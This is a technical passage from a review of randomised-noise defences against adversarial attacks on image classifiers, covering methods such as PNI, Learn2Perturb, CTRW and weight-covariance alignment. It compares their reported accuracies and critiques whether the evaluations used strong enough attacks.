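PNI can act on the input, the activations or the weights. For each value $v_i$ in layer $l$, Rakin and colleagues compute

$$\tilde v_i=v_i+\alpha_l\,\eta_i,\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_l^2)$$

where $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of the layer's own values and $\alpha_l$ is a learned coefficient. With noise on the weights, a coefficient of 0.25 means that the noise is a quarter as large as the spread of the weights. Each layer has one coefficient, so ResNet-20, a small 20-layer network with about 270,000 parameters, needs only 20 of them.

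Training can make noise of a fixed scale ineffective by enlarging the weights. PNI avoids this by tying the noise to $\sigma_l$, so doubling the weights also doubles the noise. The noise can shrink relative to a layer's weights only if $\alpha_l$ shrinks.

Training adjusts $\alpha_l$ by gradient descent, like any other parameter. The noise draw counts as a constant, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha_l}=\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial\tilde v_i}\,\eta_i$$

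Suppose a layer has two weights, the draw is (0.1, −0.2), and the derivatives of the loss with respect to the noisy weights are 3 and 1. Multiplying each draw by its derivative and adding the results gives 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The sum is positive because this draw moved the weights in a direction that raises the loss, so gradient descent lowers the coefficient a little. Every coefficient starts at 0.25. Rakin and colleagues exempt the coefficients from weight decay, which usually pulls all parameters slightly towards zero, because it would shrink the noise.

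The loss gives equal weight to clean and attacked images:

$$L=\tfrac12\,L(\text{clean images})+\tfrac12\,L(\text{attacked images})$$

The attacked images are generated by running PGD against the current network with its noise switched on. In the preprint, Rakin and colleagues add that the training attack moves each image away from the class the network predicts for it, rather than from its true class. This prevents the network from learning to infer the true class from the perturbation.

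### Where the noise survives

The small-noise expansion explains why the coefficients shrink. Noise raises the average loss by half the noise variance times the trace of the Hessian $H$. Under PNI the variance is $\alpha^2\sigma^2$, so if $\sigma$ stays fixed, the derivative of the average loss with respect to $\alpha$ is about $\alpha\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$. As long as the trace is positive, each training step shrinks $\alpha$ by a fraction of its current value.

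In a 2019 experiment with weight noise in a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reduced all 20 noise coefficients from 0.25 to 0.009 or less. The trained network had 92.1% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD.

With adversarial training, the first five layers ended with noise coefficients of 0.146, 0.081, 0.049, 0.097 and 0.771, and the other 15 ended at 0.033 or less. Adversarial training also removed most of the noise, and only one coefficient finished above its starting value. The trained network nearly has just one very noisy layer, close to the input, where the noise is about three-quarters as large as the spread of the weights.

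Rakin and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium between too much noise, which hurts accuracy on clean and attacked images, and too little, which doesn't regularise the network. That explains why the noise doesn't grow without limit, but not why a coefficient increases, since the training loss doesn't measure a lack of regularisation.

The curvature of the loss may be what pushes the noise coefficient up. An attack moves an image towards a peak of the loss, where the loss curves downwards and the trace of the Hessian can be negative. When the trace is negative, noise lowers the average loss on the attacked image, so gradient descent raises the coefficient. The effect should be greatest in early layers, where noise acts most like a change to the image. This is only a conjecture, but if it is right, the noise persists because it weakens the attack used in training, which doesn't necessarily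 make the weights more robust.

Another experiment by Rakin and colleagues fits this idea. When they generated the training attacks on the network without its noise, the fifth layer's noise coefficient grew to 5.856 and the others fell to 0.006 or less. Clean accuracy was 71.0%, but accuracy under PGD was only 18.1%. They suspect that the gradients exploded. But noise also most easily disrupts attacks aimed at a noise-free network, so training would have strongly favoured adding noise.

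### Noise on the input, the activations or the weights

The baseline ResNet-20, adversarially trained without noise, reached 83.8% clean accuracy and 39.1% robust accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255. PNI on the weights raised these to 84.9% and 45.9%. The table shows the 2019 results for each noise position. For the last two columns, Rakin and colleagues switched off the noise in the trained network before both the attack and the test.

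| Position of the noise | Clean, noise on | PGD, noise on | Clean, noise off | PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | – | 83.8% | 39.1% |
| Weights | 84.9% | 45.9% | 85.5% | 31.5% |
| Input image | 85.1% | 43.3% | 84.8% | 34.9% |
| Outputs of each layer | 85.2% | 43.8% | 85.2% | 33.9% |
| Inputs of each layer | 84.7% | 43.6% | 84.0% | 33.5% |
| Weights and outputs | 85.1% | 43.6% | 84.9% | 33.2% |
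| Weights and inputs | 84.3% | 43.8% | 84.4% | 33.3% |

Adding noise only to the image gave more than half the gain that weight noise gave. Combining weight and activation noise did no better than activation noise alone. Training sets the noise coefficients, so adding a second source of noise doesn't necessarily increase the total noise.

With the noise on, weight noise gave the best results and image noise the worst, but the two swapped places when the noise was switched off. Switching it off reduced accuracy by 14.5 percentage points with weight noise and 8.4 with image noise. The advantage of weight noise therefore came entirely from the effect of the noise during the attack and the test, not from better weights.

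Rakin and colleagues say they don't fully understand why weight noise did best. They suspect it helps that weight noise disturbs every connection separately, while activation noise disturbs whole units. Another possible reason is that weight noise is the same at every position of the image, so averaging over positions doesn't cancel it. Gradients might then vary more from one draw of the noise to the next, which would make a standard attack less accurate.

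### What is left when the noise is off

For most network sizes, a model trained with PNI and tested without its noise was less robust than the baseline. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD for deeper networks and for versions of ResNet-20 with more channels per layer.

| Network | Baseline | PNI on weights, noise on | PNI on weights, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.5% |
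| ResNet-32 | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-20, 1.5 times as wide | 42.0% | 46.7% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-20, twice as wide | 43.1% | 46.1% | 39.1% |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

ResNet-56 is the exception, at 1.5 points above its baseline, but this is not enough to conclude that PNI improves the weights of deep networks. The gain with the noise on is 6.8 points for ResNet-20, 1.4 for ResNet-32 and 7.7 for ResNet-44, with no obvious pattern, and the baseline gets slightly worse from ResNet-32 to ResNet-56. The reported spreads of 0.1 to 0.3 points come from repeating each test five times, apparently on a single trained network, so they don't show how much retraining would change the results.

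PNI also affects clean accuracy less consistently than the ResNet-20 result suggests. With the noise on, PNI raised clean accuracy for five of the seven networks but lowered it from 85.9% to 84.7% for ResNet-44 and by 0.1 points for the double-width network.

Another weakness in the comparison is that Rakin and colleagues don't specify whether the baseline used the same half-clean, half-adversarial loss as PNI. They call the baseline "vanilla" adversarial training and cite Mądry and colleagues, whose loss uses only attacked images. If the baseline also used that loss, the two networks differ in their loss as well as their noise.

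Adding clean images to adversarial training tends to raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. With its noise off, the PNI version of ResNet-20 has 1.6 points more clean accuracy than the baseline and 7.7 points less robust accuracy. Part of the drop in robust accuracy could therefore come from the clean images in its training loss. If so, the noise harmed the weights less than the table suggests, and the gain in clean accuracy may have nothing to do with noise.

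The drop from 45.9% to 31.5% doesn't depend on the baseline, because both figures come from the same weights. The noise may have been protecting attacked images or spoiling the attacker's gradients. Rakin and colleagues reject the second explanation, partly because PNI passed a checklist for obfuscated gradients. For example, PGD did more damage than FGSM, and an attack with an unlimited budget reduced accuracy to zero.

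They also increased the number of PGD steps on a larger network, ResNet-18. Accuracy stopped falling at about 40 steps, and PNI was still more accurate than the baseline at 100. They argue that enough steps should have broken the defence if the noise were only misleading the attack.

This argument fails if the step size stays the same. Suppose the attack changes each pixel value in steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.031, so that the value can move about three steps either way. If a gradient from one noise draw has the right sign 58% of the time, the value moves back and forth and ends up, on average, only about 40% of the way to the edge where it does the most damage, whether the attack takes 40 steps or 1,000. If the attacker averages 20 gradients per step and gets the sign right 81% of the time, the value gets about 90% of the way on average. Much smaller steps would also help, because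 more of their errors would cancel within the budget. An attack that often steps in the wrong direction would therefore be expected to plateau at 40 steps, and averaging gradients with EOT is a better test.

PNI helped less against the C&W attack than against PGD. On the widest ResNet-20, PNI raised robust accuracy under PGD by three percentage points, but the average $L_2$ change C&W needed to fool the network was 1.97 for the baseline and 1.95 with PNI. On ResNet-18, the change needed rose from 2.39 to 2.62 with PNI.

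### Learn2Perturb: pushing the noise up

In *Learn2Perturb*, Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) consider the shrinking coefficients PNI's main weakness. They argue that adversarial training slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the activations after every convolution and gives each activation its own noise scale $\theta$. ResNet-20 then has about 188,000 noise scales, compared with 20 in PNI.

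The training alternates between two updates. One adjusts the network's weights while the noise scales stay fixed, so the network learns to classify despite the current noise. The other holds the weights fixed and adjusts the scales to reduce

$$L-\gamma\,\frac{\sqrt\theta}{\tau}$$

with the second term summed over all the scales. The loss $L$ usually favours less noise, while the second term rewards more. The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of this reward, and $\tau$ grows with the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, so that the pressure gradually eases.

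The square root makes the upward push strongest where the noise is weakest. The derivative of $\sqrt\theta$ is $1/(2\sqrt\theta)$, which is 5 at a scale of 0.01 and 0.5 at a scale of 1. Jeddi and colleagues also set a minimum scale and raise any smaller value to it. They train the network for 20 epochs before turning on the noise, and they also use PGD adversarial training.

In Learn2Perturb, unlike PNI, the noise doesn't scale with the size of the values it is added to. Training can enlarge the activations, so a large noise scale $\theta$ doesn't prove that the noise still has much effect on the network.

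In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, Learn2Perturb reached 51.1% robust accuracy on ResNet-20 under seven-step PGD, compared with 39.1% for the baseline and 45.9% for PNI. Clean accuracy was 83.6%, about the same as the baseline's. On ResNet-18, robust accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 43.9% for the baseline, and clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 85.3%.

Jeddi and colleagues also tried a version in which the reward alone sets the noise scales, without the classification loss. On ResNet-20, its robust accuracy was 50.2%, 0.9 points lower than when the loss also influenced the scales, and its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. On ResNet-18, robust accuracy was 2.7 points lower and clean accuracy was 2.8 points lower. So most of the gain in robust accuracy came from keeping the noise large, and letting the classification loss shape the noise mainly preserved clean accuracy.

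More noise also makes the attacker's gradients less accurate. When Jeddi and colleagues averaged each PGD gradient across 80 simulated noise draws, Learn2Perturb's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.3%, about three points below the ResNet-18 result. They concluded that the method does not obfuscate gradients. The small drop partly supports this conclusion, but it also shows that plain PGD slightly overstated the method's robustness.

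Their C&W results are much weaker evidence of robustness. They varied the attack's confidence $\kappa$, the margin by which the wrong class must lead for the attack to count as successful. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 as $\kappa$ increases.

| Confidence $\kappa$ | Adversarial training | PNI | Learn2Perturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 66.9% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 34.0% | 76.4% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 16.0% | 66.5% |
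| 5 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 34.8% |

C&W has no perturbation budget, so a working attack should fool every network, as it does those defended by adversarial training alone. At zero confidence, the attack stops as soon as the wrong class is ahead, and the next noise draw often restores the right answer. Requiring the wrong class to lead by 5 is enough to make PNI fail almost completely. Learn2Perturb withstands larger required leads, as expected of a network with more noise, but these figures don't show that fooling it takes a larger change to the image.

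### CTRW: a floor under the noise

Constrained Trainable Random Weights (CTRW) puts a limit on the noise instead of rewarding it. Ma, Dong and Xu, in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (2023), multiply a layer's input, element by element, by random numbers

$$W=\mu+\sigma\,\delta,\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

and learn both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for every element. They call these numbers weights, but the effect is to multiply each activation by a noisy factor. The convolution's own weights stay the same from draw to draw.

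The lower limit on $\sigma$ comes directly from the idea of misleading the attacker. When an attacker computes the gradient through this layer, it picks up the factor $W$. If two draws of $W$ point in similar directions, their gradients do too, and an attack on one draw will work on the other. Ma and colleagues therefore require the cosine between two draws to be close to zero or negative with at least a chosen probability. They derive the condition

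$$\sum_i\sigma_i\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon'-\sum_i\mu_i}{a\sum_i|W_i|}$$

where $\epsilon'$ is close to zero and $a$ is a negative number that sets the probability. Since the sum of the means is positive, the numerator is negative too, and the bound is a positive amount of noise.

In the simple case where every element has the same mean $\mu$ and scale $\sigma$, the cosine between two draws is about $\mu^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$. It is 0.8 when the scale is half the mean, 0.5 when they are equal and 0.1 when the scale is three times the mean. In the trained CIFAR-10 network, about 46% of the sampled pairs met the target with the bound. Without it, none did, and the smallest cosine was 0.78.

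An upper limit on the noise is meant to protect clean accuracy. Ma and colleagues estimate how large the noise can be before two draws give noticeably different outputs by following it through the later layers, which they treat as linear. For their CIFAR-10 set-up, they set the lower limit on the sum of all the noise scales at 1,000 and estimate the upper limit at about 2,400. The training algorithm enforces only the lower limit, raising the scales whenever their sum falls below it.

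Reducing the hand-set sum from 1,024 to 1 lowered robust accuracy from 67.7% to 54.6%, but clean accuracy only from 85.1% to 83.6%. Above the upper limit, both clean and robust accuracy fell.

The table shows the 2023 results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. All four networks were adversarially trained, and PGD took 20 steps.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
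|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without noise | 81.8% | 56.7% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| CTRW without the bound | 83.6% | 58.9% | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| Noise fixed at the lower bound | 82.6% | 65.2% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| CTRW | 83.7% | 66.5% | 69.5% | 73.6% |

Nearly all of the gain under PGD depends on the lower bound on the noise scales. Without it, most of the scales shrank almost to zero and robust accuracy was only 2.4 points above the baseline. Fixing the noise at the lower bound, without learning the scales, came within 1.7 points of the full method. As with Learn2Perturb, keeping the noise large mattered far more than learning its distribution.

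The order of the attacks in the table is a reason for caution about the CTRW results. On the baseline, 20-step PGD lowers accuracy more than single-step FGSM, and AutoAttack lowers it the most. With CTRW, FGSM lowers accuracy the most and AutoAttack the least. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, so it should lower accuracy at least as much as plain PGD. Both reversals appear once the bound forces the noise to stay large.

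The test procedure helps explain this. As Ma and colleagues describe it, the attacker samples one noise draw and runs every PGD step against it, and the network then classifies the resulting image with a different draw. This transfers an attack on one network to another. It lacks even the partial averaging that ordinary PGD gets from a new draw at each step.

If the scale is three times the mean and the later layers respond in the same way to every draw, a gradient from one draw achieves about 32% of the effect of the mean gradient. Twenty equal steps would reach about 83% with a new draw at each step, but only about 32% with the same draw throughout, because the errors would be the same every time. More steps on that draw would only fit the perturbation more closely to a draw that the defender won't use. That may be why robust accuracy stayed at about 69% from 10 to 100 steps.

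AutoAttack's higher figure is probably also due to the fact that it can stop working on an image as soon as the network misclassifies it, even if the error came from a chance noise draw. The network may then classify the image correctly on a new draw. PGD runs for all 20 steps. Ma and colleagues don't mention using the version of AutoAttack for random defences.

The CTRW results with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest class boundary, show that little noise is needed to undo a minimal change to an image. The baseline's accuracy under DeepFool was 0.35%. Without the bound, CTRW lost most of its noise and was barely more robust than the baseline under PGD, but its accuracy under DeepFool was still 78.4%. With the bound, its accuracy was 82.5%, almost as high as on clean images.

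Ma and colleagues tried the random factors at the front of different groups of layers in ResNet-18 and found that they worked best at the first convolution, near the network's input. They then compared four positions around that convolution.

| Position of the random factors | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| On the convolution's input | 83.7% | 69.3% |
| On its output | 78.1% | 59.1% |
| On both | 72.7% | 49.5% |
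| On its weights | 68.1% | 55.3% |

This agrees with PNI, which kept its largest coefficients in early layers, but seems to contradict PNI's finding that weight noise works best. But the comparison between input and weights isn't fair, because Ma and colleagues left all other settings unchanged. The fall in clean accuracy to 68.1% suggests the noise was too strong for the convolution's weights, whereas PNI could have reduced the noise.

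*Adversarial Robustness via Deformable Convolution with Stochasticity* (Ma, Huang and colleagues) acknowledges that random defences can be sensitive to their noise settings, which makes them hard to carry over to new datasets. Learning the noise scales under a fixed limit only partly avoids this problem, because someone still has to choose the limit.

### Weight-covariance alignment: noise before the last layer

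Weight-covariance alignment rewards noise that disturbs the class scores. It adds Gaussian noise with a learned covariance $\Sigma$ just before the final linear layer, and *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* justifies this with a bound for two classes. Let $m$ be the margin without noise, and let $w$ be the final layer's weights. The noise gives the margin a standard deviation of $s=\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$, so a single-draw prediction is right with probability $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an attack can lower the margin by at most $\Delta$, then

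$$\text{loss of accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

because the slope of $\Phi$ is never more than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$.

Training therefore tries to make $s$ large. It minimises

$$L-\sum_c\ln\!\big(w_c^\top\Sigma w_c\big)+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

where $w_c$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $c$. The logarithm rewards noise in the directions that the final layer uses, and the last term stops training from collecting the reward just by enlarging the weights. The covariance can include correlations between activations, so the noise can line up with weight vectors that point in any direction.

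The bound limits the accuracy lost to an attack but doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy. For example, if the margin is 1 and an attack lowers it by 2, the probability of a correct answer falls from 84% to 16% with $s=1$, and from 60% to 40% with $s=4$. The larger noise reduces the loss from 68 points to 20, but partly by making the network less likely to classify the clean image correctly. If the attack makes the noise-free margin negative, no amount of noise can raise the probability of a correct answer above 50%. High robust accuracy therefore requires training to enlarge the margins relative to how much an attack can lower them.

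In experiments published in 2021, the method used only clean images for training and seemed to do better than any of the adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with the method had 93.2% clean accuracy and 71.4% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255, with gradients averaged over 50 draws. The undefended network had 93.3% and 3.9%. With a separate noise scale for each activation and no correlations, robust accuracy was 55.9%. On SVHN, robust accuracy was 85.7% with the full method, 40.1% without correlations and 23.5% for the undefended network, and clean accuracy was 93.4% for all three.

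Adversarial training brought no further benefit. On CIFAR-10, training only on attacked images gave 88.1% clean and 70.4% robust accuracy, and training on a mixture of clean and attacked images gave 90.0% and 70.7%. The paper concludes from this that the defence needs only clean images. But adversarial training is very effective for ordinary networks, so its failure to help here could also mean that the attack missed the perturbations that matter.

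A control experiment strengthens this suspicion. The researchers trained an ordinary network without noise, froze its weights, and then trained only the noise. Clean accuracy stayed at 93.1%, but robust accuracy under PGD rose from 3.9% to 41.6%. Better weights can't explain the gain, since the weights were frozen. Real protection would require the noise to correct the predictions for many attacked images while hardly affecting clean ones, which is possible only if the attack leaves the attacked images close to a decision boundary.

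Robust accuracy also changed surprisingly little as the perturbation budget grew. Under PGD with 100 random restarts, it had already fallen to 73.2% at a budget of 1/255, but was still 71.2% at 8/255 and 69.7% at 16/255. A budget 16 times as large lets the attacker change the input far more, so the near-constant accuracy suggests that PGD stopped making progress. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 49.0% at 8/255. On the undefended network at the same budget, PGD did more damage than Square Attack, as a white-box attack should.

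The paper argues that the defence's gradients are not obfuscated, partly because PGD did more damage than an attack that changes one pixel. But a one-pixel attack has a completely different budget, and the paper also reports a stronger result from Square Attack. The defence's designers, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, later found in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) that retrained versions of this defence, PNI and Learn2Perturb all lost accuracy under a stronger attack.

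### Noise that training cannot remove

Preble and colleagues' covariance method, from June 2026, avoids vanishing noise in another way. They measure the shape of the noise and set its total variance by hand, so gradient descent changes neither. Because they freeze the early layers, later training can't make the noise relatively smaller by enlarging the activations that receive it.

Preble and colleagues also compared their noise method with adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST. Under PGD with a strength of 0.10, noise with full covariance at the second convolution gave 57% robust accuracy. A network without noise reached 74% after training on images of which 80% were attacked with PGD. The comparison is not quite even, since adversarial training adjusts every layer while the noise method retrains only four of the six. They present the method as a proof of concept and did not report combining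 the noise with adversarial training.

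## Clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Designers of noise defences usually report both clean and robust accuracy. Rakin and colleagues report that PNI improves both compared with plain adversarial training. Other methods improve one but worsen the other, and adversarial training with different settings might achieve the same trade-off without noise.

### Moving along the trade-off curve or beyond it

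On a graph with clean accuracy along the bottom and robust accuracy up the side, each trained network is one point. Adversarial training without noise can produce many such points, because the trainer chooses how much the attacked images count. Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off*, write the loss as

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L(\text{clean images})+\lambda\,L(\text{attacked images})$$

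Ordinary training has $\lambda=0$, and training only on attacked images has $\lambda=1$. Raising $\lambda$ usually lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy, so the points form a downward-sloping curve. A noise defence improves on this trade-off only if it lies above the curve, because the designer could get the same result as any point on the curve by changing $\lambda$.

There is an even simpler way to trade one kind of accuracy for the other. Take an ordinary network with clean accuracy $C_1$ and robust accuracy $R_1$, and an adversarially trained one with $C_2$ and $R_2$. For each image, pick the ordinary network with probability $q$. On average,

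$$C=qC_1+(1-q)C_2,\qquad R\ge qR_1+(1-q)R_2$$

The second part holds because the attacker has to use the same altered image against both networks, and that image can't do more damage to either network than one made for that network alone.

Araujo and colleagues reported in 2020 that an ordinary network had 94% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy under PGD, while an adversarially trained one had 85% and 43%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that randomly using the ordinary network for two images in nine, and the adversarially trained one for the rest, would give 87% clean accuracy and at least 33% robust accuracy. A noise defence with 87% clean accuracy would therefore need more than 33% robust accuracy under the same attack to improve on randomly choosing between the two networks.

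Clean accuracy can be measured directly, but robust accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound, because a better attack can lower it. If noise only makes the attacker's gradients less useful, measured robust accuracy rises while clean accuracy stays the same, which looks like a real improvement in the trade-off between the two.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Rakin and colleagues found that making ResNet-20 four times as wide raised robust accuracy about as much as adding PNI did.

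The networks being compared should also have the same share of clean images in their training loss, because that share determines the balance between clean and robust accuracy before noise is added.

Robust accuracies at different perturbation budgets aren't comparable. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for an adversarially trained PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, without noise. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy fell from 47.0% at 8/255 to 33.3% at 12/255 and 22.3% at 16/255, a steep drop that is normal for a working attack.

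If the attacker gets the same number of gradient draws against every random network, the noisiest network faces the least accurate attack. It would be fairer to add draws for each network separately until its robust accuracy stops falling.

### Four versions of ResNet-20

Dziedzic and Krishnan ran the most direct comparison in 2020, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They tested adversarial training alone, fixed activation noise alone (as in RSE), PNI, and fixed activation noise combined with adversarial training. They attacked the networks with PGD and C&W.

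They reported state-of-the-art robustness for the combination. Learn2Perturb and CTRW later found, consistent with this result, that adversarially trained networks are more accurate under attack when something stops training from removing the noise. Fixing the noise scale is the simplest way to stop this.

The effect of the noise itself is best judged by comparing the combination with adversarial training alone. The comparison with PNI is harder to interpret because PNI's best-known version puts noise on the weights, so the two networks can differ in where the noise is added as well as in how its scale is set.

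PGD is a more informative test than C&W for networks with noise. C&W makes only a minimal change to the input, which a fresh draw of the noise can often undo, so its results tend to overstate the robustness of any such network.

On CIFAR-10, the network with noise alone used a noise scale of 0.2 on the image and 0.1 inside the network. On SVHN, it used 0.08 on the image and 0.07 inside the network. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the image noise was more than six times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, but less than three times on SVHN.

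One likely reason for using less noise on SVHN is that its images have less contrast. Pixel values across the training set have a standard deviation of about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for CIFAR-10, so noise of a given size hides more of the image. But the difference in contrast alone would justify reducing the noise only from 0.2 to 0.16. The rest of the reduction may be because telling two digits apart can depend on a stroke a few pixels wide, while a ship or a horse fills much of the frame.

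Learning the scale of the activation noise failed on SVHN. A likely reason is that noise that obscures thin strokes makes both clean and attacked images harder to classify, so even adversarial training does little to preserve it. If so, the failure stems from the loss, which doesn't reward noise in itself, and activation noise of a well-chosen size might still help.

### Defending against two kinds of attack at once

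Noise and adversarial training might complement each other if each protected against a different kind of perturbation. Adversarial training against $L_\infty$ attacks gives weaker protection against $L_2$ attacks, while the certificates for Gaussian noise are naturally stated in $L_2$. In *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019), Araujo, Meunier and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with a large network, WideResNet-28-10. They added either Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.25 or uniform noise with a parameter of 0.2 to the input image.

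PGD took 20 steps, with a budget of 0.031 in $L_\infty$ or 0.83 in $L_2$, chosen so that the two sets of allowed changes would have about the same volume. Against the noisy networks, the attacker used EOT to average over noise draws. The last column of the table gives accuracy under C&W, which minimised the $L_2$ length of the change and had no budget.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, $L_\infty$ | PGD, $L_2$ | C&W |
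|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $L_\infty$ adversarial training | 85% | 43% | 37% | 0% |
| $L_2$ adversarial training | 85% | 37% | 52% | 0% |
| Both, using the more damaging attack | 80% | 37% | 50% | 0% |
| Both, choosing the attack at random | 80% | 40% | 55% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise alone | 79% | 23% | 34% | 33% |
| Uniform noise alone | 87% | 22% | 36% | 53% |
| $L_\infty$ adversarial training, Gaussian noise | 74% | 35% | 43% | 30% |
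| $L_\infty$ adversarial training, uniform noise | 80% | 40% | 39% | 41% |
| $L_2$ adversarial training, Gaussian noise | 79% | 23% | 34% | 33% |
| $L_2$ adversarial training, uniform noise | 87% | 22% | 37% | 34% |

Noise alone did badly under $L_\infty$ attacks. The network with uniform noise had 87% clean accuracy and 22% robust accuracy, 11 points below what the weighted coin would guarantee. The network with Gaussian noise did worse than $L_\infty$ adversarial training in every column except C&W. Araujo and colleagues also combined the two kinds of noise, but this did no better than uniform noise alone.

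Adding uniform noise to $L_\infty$ adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by five points and accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks by three, but raised accuracy under $L_2$ attacks by two. Gaussian noise lowered clean accuracy by eleven points and accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks by eight, but raised accuracy under $L_2$ attacks by six.

Adversarial training without noise, choosing at random between $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks, gave the same 80% clean accuracy and 40% accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks as adversarial training with uniform noise. Under $L_2$ attacks it gave 55% instead of 39%. The main remaining argument for noise here is training time, since training on both attacks took two days on four GPUs and ordinary adversarial training took one.

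The 2019 paper nevertheless concluded that noise with adversarial training was the best defence overall. It ranked each defence by its lowest accuracy across the attacks, and every network without noise had zero accuracy under C&W. But a network defended only by uniform noise kept 53% accuracy under C&W, compared with 36% under PGD with a strict $L_2$ budget. C&W had no such budget, so it should have reduced accuracy at least as much as PGD did. The C&W results are therefore a poor basis for ranking the defences.

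In *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, the 2020 version of this work, Araujo and colleagues left C&W out of the comparison and found adversarial training with uniform noise weaker than training on both attacks at random.

The two rows for $L_2$ adversarial training with noise also look wrong. On clean images and under PGD, they match the rows for noise alone almost exactly, although the same training without noise raised accuracy under $L_2$ attacks from 0% to 52%. The noise may have cancelled this benefit, but a mistake in the experiment or the table seems at least as likely, so these two rows should be treated as weak evidence.

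All of these experiments added noise to the image. Noise in the inner layers or weights might still do better, but it would also need to be compared with adversarial training, under a different mix of attacks.

### Turning the noise up and down after training

Kundu and colleagues used weight noise to deliberately adjust the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. They first took a ResNet-20 trained with PNI on CIFAR-10 and reduced its noise step by step, which raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

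Rakin and colleagues report that turning on PNI's weight noise lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 points and raises accuracy under seven-step PGD by about 14 points, a gain of more than 20 points for each point lost. In the experiments of Araujo and colleagues, switching from ordinary to $L_\infty$ adversarial training gained fewer than five points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Weight noise may really be that efficient, but the same result would appear if the noise corrupted the gradients that a standard attack uses.

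Kundu and colleagues then developed FLOAT, which trains one network to operate at both ends of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Half the images in each batch are clean and pass through the ordinary weights. The other half are attacked with seven-step PGD and pass through the same weights with learned noise added. The network also has two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images. These layers rescale each channel to a standard mean and variance.

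In the 2022 tests on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 had 94.8% clean accuracy and 22.5% robust accuracy in its clean setting, and 89.1% and 56.7% in its robust setting. The user can switch between these settings at any time, or scale the noise to a level in between.

The normalisation changes along with the noise, so the noise may not explain this change. One of the paper's comparisons separates the two fairly well. At an intermediate setting of 0.2, one rule used the attacked-image normalisation with 20% of the learned noise, while another used the clean-image normalisation with 40%. Averaged over five datasets, the second rule gave clean accuracy 4.95 points higher and robust accuracy 12.37 points lower. If noise were the main influence, doubling it should have lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy.

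Once-for-all adversarial training, the older method that FLOAT competes with, adds no noise to the weights. It also has two sets of normalisation, and its robust accuracy drops sharply at the same switch.

There is still some evidence that FLOAT does better than the trade-off curve. Kundu and colleagues attacked its CIFAR-10 network with the version of AutoAttack for random defences, and it was more robust than separately trained networks of similar or lower clean accuracy. But those networks had only one set of normalisation layers, while FLOAT has two. Comparing FLOAT with a network that has two sets and no noise would show how much the noise contributed. Once-for-all adversarial training produces a network close to this. Its trade-off was similar to FLOAT's under FGSM and 20-step PGD, but Kundu and colleagues did not include it in the AutoAttack comparison.

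On SVHN, Kundu and colleagues trained WideResNet-16-8 and found that FLOAT performed as well as or better than both alternatives under PGD. They report these results in a graph, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The other notable SVHN result for a random network comes from weight-covariance alignment, which gained 62 points on the graph under ten-step PGD. Since the same defence's CIFAR-10 scores barely changed with the perturbation budget, this gain is more likely to reflect a weak attack than a robust network.

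Adding noise only after adversarial training seems to change little. *Noisy Computations during Inference* (2018) tested this with a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and reported that accuracy under a black-box version of PGD rose from 66.5% to 67.7%, averaged over 20 noisy runs. The paper restricts its claim to black-box attacks because random gradients can make a network look more robust to white-box attacks than it is.

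### What networks without noise now reach

RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, provides a more recent comparison for the noise results from 2019 and 2020. It tests networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the ranking's 98 entries for this test, published between 2018 and 2024. RobustBench's original rules excluded random classifiers, on the grounds that such defences often only make gradient attacks harder. The ranking is therefore a good record of what is possible without noise at test time.

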